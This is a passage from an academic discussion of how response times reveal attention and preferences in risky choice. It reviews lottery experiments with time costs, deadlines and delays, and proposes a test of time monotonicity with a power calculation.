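In the earlier example, 90% of the faster half and 50% of the slower half chose the safe lottery. When the faster half has finished, 45% of all people have chosen the safe lottery and 5% the risky one. The slower half adds 25% to each, so the risky share never exceeds 30% and stays below the safe share. Unless the few early risky choices came before most of the safe ones, the condition holds and the safe lottery is better on average. Wei's test with a shared ranking led to the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

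If the variation in value is symmetric around its average, response times can reveal preferences between options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose 80% of people choose z over x, and the average difference in value is m. The 20% who choose x have a difference below zero, so by symmetry another 20% have a difference above 2m. These are the fastest quarter of the people who choose z. The slowest person in this quarter has a difference of exactly 2m, so her response time is a measure of m. For any pair in which a majority p chooses z, the researcher can find the slowest response time among the fastest (1 − p)/p of the choices for z. If this time is longer for z against x than for z against y, then x is closer to z in value and therefore better than y.

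Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested the method on two sets of choices between risky options. It predicted new choices better than standard estimates based on a formula for utility. This is a good reason to use response times, but it does not show that people considered every option.

Echenique and colleagues make stronger assumptions and estimate how large the difference is. They code a choice of one option as 1 and of the other as −1, then divide the average choice by the average response time. Under evidence accumulation with a constant boundary, this ratio equals v/b, so it equals the value difference v only when b = 1. In the first table, 88% accuracy gives an average choice of 0.76, and the mean time is also 0.76, so the ratio is 1. When v is 0.25, the average choice is 0.245 and the mean time is 0.98, so the ratio is 0.25.

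Their general method needs only a formula for this ratio, not the full distribution of choices and times, so it also works when people start each trial with a leaning towards one option that varies across trials. It extends to menus with more than two options through race models, in which each option has its own total and the first total to reach the boundary determines the choice.

Echenique and colleagues estimated preferences with and without response times for 100 people who chose between money now and ten dollars later. They used 100 choices from each person to predict about 40 of that person's other choices. The error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without them. Using response times also made almost 90% of people appear more patient.

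They estimated a separate model for each person, which avoids mistaking caution for weaker preferences when comparing people. A more careful person with a boundary of 2 has half the ratio of someone with a boundary of 1, even if they value the options identically. The experiment behind Wei's data recorded too few choices per person for separate estimates.

| | Wei | Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Echenique and colleagues, with evidence accumulation |
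|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Perhaps only some | Both | Both |
| Why people choose a worse option | They overlooked the better one | Their valuations vary | Their impressions are noisy |
| How tastes relate to speed | Not at all | Stronger preferences are faster | Stronger preferences are faster on average |
| What a slow choice suggests | More options considered | A close decision | A close decision or a careful person |

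Each approach can produce wrong inferences when the other's assumptions hold. If someone reads only the safe lottery and chooses it after four seconds, the methods based on strength of preference classify her as strongly preferring it. If someone considers both lotteries and slowly chooses the one she usually likes less, Wei's model classifies her as having overlooked the other.

Wei's preference stability is compatible with the idea that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger, but only in special cases, for example when people who prefer the safe lottery and people who prefer the risky one have equally strong preferences. If they also consider both lotteries and always choose their favourite, the share choosing the safe one is the same at every response time. When that share changes, a researcher who knows only the choices and response times cannot tell whether attention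 or strength of preference caused the change.

On larger menus, a person may choose slowly because she makes many comparisons, because a few of them are close, or both. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who keeps one option in mind as the current favourite and compares it with others one at a time. Each comparison takes time and may go wrong, and she can make only a limited number. If the limit is tight, she never reaches some of the options.

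### Observations that would separate the two readings

A useful test compares people who face the same menu but differ in how close the decision is for them. With the safe and risky lotteries, it is closest for people with a σ of roughly 0.27. A researcher could estimate each person's σ from their other choices. Response times should peak near 0.27 if slow choices are close decisions, but not if people differ only in how many lotteries they planned to read. The absence of a peak would not rule out close decisions as the cause of slow choices, though, because people who find the decision hopeless may give up quickly, as Gonçalves showed.

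Satisficing can also make response times depend on tastes, since people stop sooner when they like what they find. To test this, the researcher could add 20 tokens to every payment. For someone with σ = 0, the difference between the lotteries stays at 5 tokens, so evidence accumulation predicts no change in speed. A satisficer with a fixed threshold would find more lotteries acceptable and stop earlier.

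The order of the lotteries on the screen should not matter if people consider all of them without favouring any position. Aguiar and colleagues found that it did matter, and that for two of the lotteries it mattered more when the sums were harder. Close decisions alone are a difficult way to explain this. But people may lean towards the first lottery before they start weighing the options, and such a lean affects fast choices most, just as stopping near the top of the screen does. To separate the two, a researcher could put a far better lottery at the bottom. People who only leaned towards the top would usually still choose the better lottery, while people who stopped reading early would miss it.

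Choosing a dominated lottery is a more direct sign that someone missed an option. None of the options on Wei's menu dominates another, but an experimenter could add a worse version of lottery 2 that pays 25 or 5 tokens instead of 30 or 10. In the account of Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, nobody who considers both would choose the worse version. Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment supports this, since at most 6% of students switched on any dominated pair when the repetitions were far apart. If many people chose the worse version on a large menu, most of them would probably have overlooked lottery 2. If fast people chose it much more often than slow ones, that would support Wei's reading, provided the fast ones were not clicking at random.

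Researchers would get the clearest evidence by hiding each lottery until the person opens it, although this may change how people choose. Suppose slow people open all five lotteries in the first ten seconds, then spend half a minute going back and forth between two of them. They are making a close decision, and the researcher can't use the extra time to infer what they missed. If they are still opening new lotteries shortly before they choose, while fast people leave several unopened, the slow people have considered more lotteries.

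## Changing how much time people have

Experimenters can change how long people take as well as record it. They can set a deadline, make people wait before answering or charge them for every second. This lets them measure how extra time affects choices, which they cannot do just by comparing fast and slow choosers.

When people choose their own times, the slow choices come disproportionately from slow readers, careful people and close decisions. Random assignment of times makes the groups alike on average in all these respects. Suppose half the pairs of lotteries in an experiment are easy and half are hard, and that two more seconds always help:

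| Chose the better lottery | In 2 seconds | In 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 90% | 94% |
| Hard pairs | 60% | 66% |
| All pairs, times assigned at random | 75% | 80% |
| All pairs, people choose their own times | 84% | 72% |

The last row assumes that people who choose their own pace decide 80% of the easy pairs in 2 seconds and 80% of the hard pairs in 4 seconds. Extra time makes choices 5 percentage points more accurate, yet the slow choices are 12 points less accurate than the fast ones.

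### Charging for each second

*Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time* (Hausfeld and Resnjanskij, 2018) found this pattern among 112 students in Konstanz. Each student chose between two lotteries 180 times, with at most 15 seconds per choice. Every round began with €3 in a time account. The account shrank by 0, 10, 30 or 100 cents a second, depending on the student's group, until it was empty. Two rounds picked at random counted for payment.

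To decide which choices were errors, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij estimated risk aversion from the choices themselves. An error is a choice of the lottery with the lower expected utility, given that estimate. If the two lotteries differ in expected utility by d, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1, then

probability of an error = Φ(−d / τ),

where τ measures how noisy the choices are. The table applies this formula to an average pair, with d = 0.11.

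| Cost per second | Mean time | Noise (τ) | Errors on an average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 seconds | 0.153 | 24% |
| 10 cents | 1.77 seconds | 0.243 | 33% |
| 30 cents | 1.70 seconds | 0.218 | 31% |
| 100 cents | 1.30 seconds | 0.283 | 35% |

This definition counts people as mistaken if they consistently follow a rule other than expected utility. But the groups faced the same pairs, so the rise in errors still indicates that hurried choices were less consistent with a stable ranking.

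Across the whole dataset, each extra second taken to choose was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of choosing the better lottery. Most of this association comes from close decisions, which are both slow and error-prone. The association disappeared when Hausfeld and Resnjanskij controlled for the difference in expected utility between the lotteries.

They then used the time cost as an *instrument*, predicting each decision time from the cost alone and comparing accuracy with the predicted times. The cost is unrelated to how hard a pair is, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. An extra second now raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.7 points, depending on which other variables they included. At 2.3 points a second, the 1.75 seconds that students saved at the highest cost would lower their accuracy by about 4 points.

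The method assumes that the cost affects accuracy only through time. If charging for time makes people concentrate harder, the method understates the benefit of time, and if it makes them anxious, the method overstates that benefit. When Hausfeld and Resnjanskij fitted an evidence-accumulation model, the boundary fell from 2.73 with no cost to 1.34 at the highest cost. Evidence also built up somewhat faster in the groups that paid for time, which suggests harder concentration, though the difference was clear only at 30 cents. Each cost had only one session of 28 students, so any other difference between sessions would look like an effect of the cost.

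Hausfeld and Resnjanskij argue that it can be sensible to spend longest on the decisions that matter least, because the value of another second depends on both how much better one lottery is and how much the extra time improves the chance of choosing it. Suppose one lottery is worth 10 tokens more than the other, and another second raises the chance of choosing it from 98% to 99%. That second is worth 0.1 tokens. If the difference is only 4 tokens but another second raises the chance from 60% to 65%, that second is worth 0.2 tokens, so it makes sense to take longer over the closer decision.

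These results could occur without anyone overlooking a lottery. The students saw only two lotteries at a time, and extra seconds could have helped them read more of the numbers or weigh the same numbers better. Data on which numbers they uncovered or looked at would have distinguished these possibilities, but the experiment recorded only choices and times.

### Deadlines and forced delays

A deadline can change people's attitude to risk, make their choices less consistent or lead them to read less. The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose someone takes the riskier lottery 36% of the time, and time pressure makes them choose at random 30% of the time. They will now take the riskier lottery 0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 40% of the time, and will seem more willing to take risks.

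In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) gave 43 people in Basel 2 seconds for each choice instead of 30, and the share of riskier choices rose from 36% to 40%. They chose 2 seconds because people in a pretest needed about 1.8 seconds just to say which of two sure amounts was larger. In a second experiment, 60 people had individual limits based on their own practice times, averaging 4.1 seconds, and the share of riskier choices rose from 34% to 38%.

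To separate taste from noise, Olschewski and Rieskamp gave each lottery a value equal to its average payment plus β times the standard deviation of its payments. A negative β means risk aversion. The probability of choosing lottery y over lottery x is

Φ((value of y − value of x) / θ),

so a larger θ means less consistent choices. In the first experiment, θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32 under time pressure. With a difference in value of 0.1, a person would choose the better lottery 75% of the time without pressure and 62% with it. In the second experiment, θ rose from 0.26 to 0.36. There was no credible change in β in either.

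The second experiment also included pairs in which one lottery dominated the other, so the researchers could count some errors without estimating anyone's tastes. People chose the dominated lottery more often under time pressure. The rate rose from 3.3% to 9.7% when the dominated lottery was the riskier one, and from 16.8% to 22.5% when it was the safer one.

Some of these people may have read less. Olschewski and Rieskamp checked whether each person's choices fitted the full calculation of value or a simpler strategy, such as comparing the lowest payments and stopping if they differed enough. The estimated share using a simpler strategy rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second, although the second rise was not quite statistically credible. This is indirect evidence about reading, because the classification is based on choices, and a person who reads every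 number but ignores most of them would make the same choices as someone who never reads the ignored ones.

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four larger experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. People chose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger amount or nothing. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. When the gamble involved gains, people took it 61% of the time under time pressure and 67% of the time after a delay. When it involved losses, they took it 53% of the time under pressure and 46% of the time after a delay.

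People under time pressure were also less consistent. As the sure gain rises, a consistent person switches from the gamble to the sure amount at most once. Depending on the experiment, 17% to 29% of people under pressure switched more than once across their gain or loss choices, compared with 3% to 15% after a delay. Unlike Olschewski and Rieskamp, Kirchler and colleagues still found a difference in risk attitude after allowing for noise, though it was small for gains. They estimated that people under pressure valued a 50% chance of $10 as much as a sure $4.58, while people who had to wait valued it as much as a sure $4.72.

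One of the Austrian experiments had a third group with no time constraint, which shows why a comparison of deadlines with delays can mislead:

| Share taking the gamble | 7-second limit | No constraint | 20-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 60% | 64% | 59% |
| Losses | 45% | 45% | 40% |

With losses, the wait changed behaviour and the deadline did not. With gains, people gambled slightly less under either constraint than when left alone.

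Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, compared a 4-second limit with a 60-second limit that hardly anyone needed. Their 176 students in Amsterdam chose between lotteries and sure amounts equal to the lotteries' average payoffs. For gains, students took the sure amount 72% of the time under pressure and 74% without it. For losses, time pressure raised that share from 47% to 60%. More random choices alone would have moved it towards 50% but not past it. The later published version reports two experiments in which time pressure again had no effect for gains and made people more cautious for losses.

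The studies therefore disagree about losses, perhaps because 4 seconds is a much tighter limit than 7. They agree more about gains, which are all that Wei's lotteries offer. With gains, hurrying people makes their choices less consistent and changes their attitude to risk little, if at all.

### Whether fast and slow choosers have the same tastes

Preference stability can fail because extra time changes what a person prefers, or because people with different preferences choose to take different amounts of time. Experiments with imposed times address the first possibility. Olschewski and Rieskamp's results suggest that preferences remain stable, as do those of Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann for gains, while Kirchler and colleagues found a small change. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found no significant change, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. At a cost of 10 cents a second,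 estimated σ fell from 0.19 to about 0.01, with a standard error of 0.12 for the difference.

The second possibility is that people who decide slowly when free to choose may have different risk attitudes from those who decide quickly. Among the 87 students without time pressure, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found practically no correlation between decision times and any of their measures of risk attitude. That supports preference stability but doesn't establish it. If very cautious and very bold people both take 3 seconds and everyone in between takes 9, the correlation can be zero even though nobody in the fast group has moderate tastes. Evidence accumulation would produce a pattern like this if people with moderate tastes found the options most nearly equal in appeal.

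Other data count against stability. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, observed 379 people in Munich both with and without a binding time limit. Each limit covered a block of 12 choices, so people had to divide the time among them. Ninety people ran out of time in at least one block. Without a binding limit, these 90 took 324 seconds over 24 choices, compared with 221 for everyone else, and chose lotteries with higher average payments. They were also estimated to be more loss averse, meaning they gave losses more weight relative to gains. Slow people did have different tastes here, but this may not hold for lotteries without losses.

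Differences like these also distort the results of experiments with deadlines if the researcher drops people who miss them. In half of the Munich choices, one lottery had only losses, and the other had a worse average but offered a possible gain. Without a binding limit, the full group took the possible gain 57.4% of the time. Under the limit, the 289 people who always finished took it 60.8% of the time. Nearly all of this 3.4-point difference comes from leaving out the other 90 people rather than from time pressure, because the same 289 had taken the possible gain 60.7% of the time without the limit.

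### Why deadlines do not establish time monotonicity

Time monotonicity could be false even if an experiment proved that people consider more lotteries when they have more time, because time monotonicity compares people who decided for themselves when to stop.

In the earlier example with two reading speeds, half the population reads all five lotteries in 5 seconds. The other half needs 5 seconds for each lottery and, if free to choose when to stop, reads only two picked at random. The table shows how many people miss lottery A.

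| Missed lottery A | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same time limit | 40% | 30% |
| People choose their own times | 0% | 60% |

With a 5-second limit, the slow readers finish one lottery and 80% of them miss A. With a 10-second limit, they finish two and 60% miss it. The fast readers never miss it, so the longer limit reduces the overall share who miss A from 40% to 30%. When people choose their own times, the fast readers stop at 5 seconds and the slow readers at 10. The share who miss A then rises with response time, from 0% to 60%, so time monotonicity fails.

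A shorter time limit could also lead people to look at more lotteries. People who know they have only 5 seconds may glance at the highest prize of every lottery, whereas with a minute they may read the lotteries one by one and stop at the first good one. Among those with a minute, the slower people might still have considered more lotteries than the faster ones.

Even with a deadline, people partly choose how long to take. With a limit of 4 seconds, the median student in Amsterdam answered after about 2.4 seconds. Sorting those students by speed would reintroduce the differences between people that random assignment had balanced across groups.

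### An experiment with free and limited time

A direct test needs a record of which lotteries people considered, as well as one group that chooses when to stop and another that does not. The menu could contain five lotteries, each with a one-half chance of paying its prize and otherwise paying nothing, with prizes of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens. Almost everyone should rank these lotteries the same way, so the researcher would know every lower set in advance. She could then use a second menu of ordinary lotteries for people whose attitudes to risk she had already measured.

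Each lottery would stay hidden until the person clicked on it, and opening one would close the previous one. The software would record every opening. All prizes would appear as plain numbers, which keeps the effort of inspecting them the same for everyone. No option would be selected at the start.

The lotteries would appear in random order. This makes the test more demanding than a fixed list would, because people who read a fixed list at the same speed satisfy time monotonicity almost automatically.

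The researcher would randomly assign people to a free group, who would stop whenever they liked, or a limited group. For the limited group, the computer would end the search at a random moment and pay out whichever lottery the person had selected by then, much as in the experiments with choice process data. Nobody could miss a deadline, so there would be no reason to exclude slow people. The threat of being cut off might make the limited group read faster, so the researcher should look at how attention changes over time within each group instead of comparing levels of attention between groups.

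In each group, she would calculate accumulated attention on every part of the menu from the openings. The free group provides the test of time monotonicity, and the limited group shows what extra time does:

| As time increases, accumulated attention | Free group | Limited group | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rises on any part of the menu | Yes | Yes | Time monotonicity holds, and extra time does not narrow attention |
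| Rises on some part of the menu | Yes | No | Slow people considered less, although extra time did not narrow attention |
| Rises on some part of the menu | Yes | Yes | Time monotonicity fails, perhaps because people forget or return to fewer lotteries |

For the last row, the researcher would have to decide whether a lottery still counts as considered after the person closes it. If every opened lottery stays in the consideration set, nobody's set can shrink, and a rise in the limited group could come only from chance. She could also ask people at the end which lotteries they remember and report both measures.

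On the menu of ordinary lotteries, she could also test preference stability by comparing the whole distribution of previously measured risk attitudes between fast and slow people in the free group. Comparing only averages would miss cases where people at both extremes are fast.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the researcher expects the share of people choosing from one lower set to fall from 50% in the faster bin to 40% in the slower one. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent choices she needs in each bin is about

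(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² = 303.

The 1.645 is the cutoff for the test, and the 0.842 sets the chance of passing it at 80%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, which would count against time monotonicity, requires the same number of people. Wei would have 57 people per bin at a single inspection cost, so she would detect a change of this size only about 29% of the time.

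Three bins would require about 900 people in the free group if each person chose once. Several choices per person would reduce that number, but not in proportion, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Five lotteries have four lower sets, and three bins form three pairs, so a full test involves 12 comparisons. A simple correction for 12 comparisons raises the requirement to about 590 choices per bin.

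Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in a single planned comparison takes about 1,230 choices per bin. With 300 choices per bin, the researcher would miss a true rise from 40% to 43% more than 80% of the time. Finding no significant rise would therefore not rule out small violations of time monotonicity.
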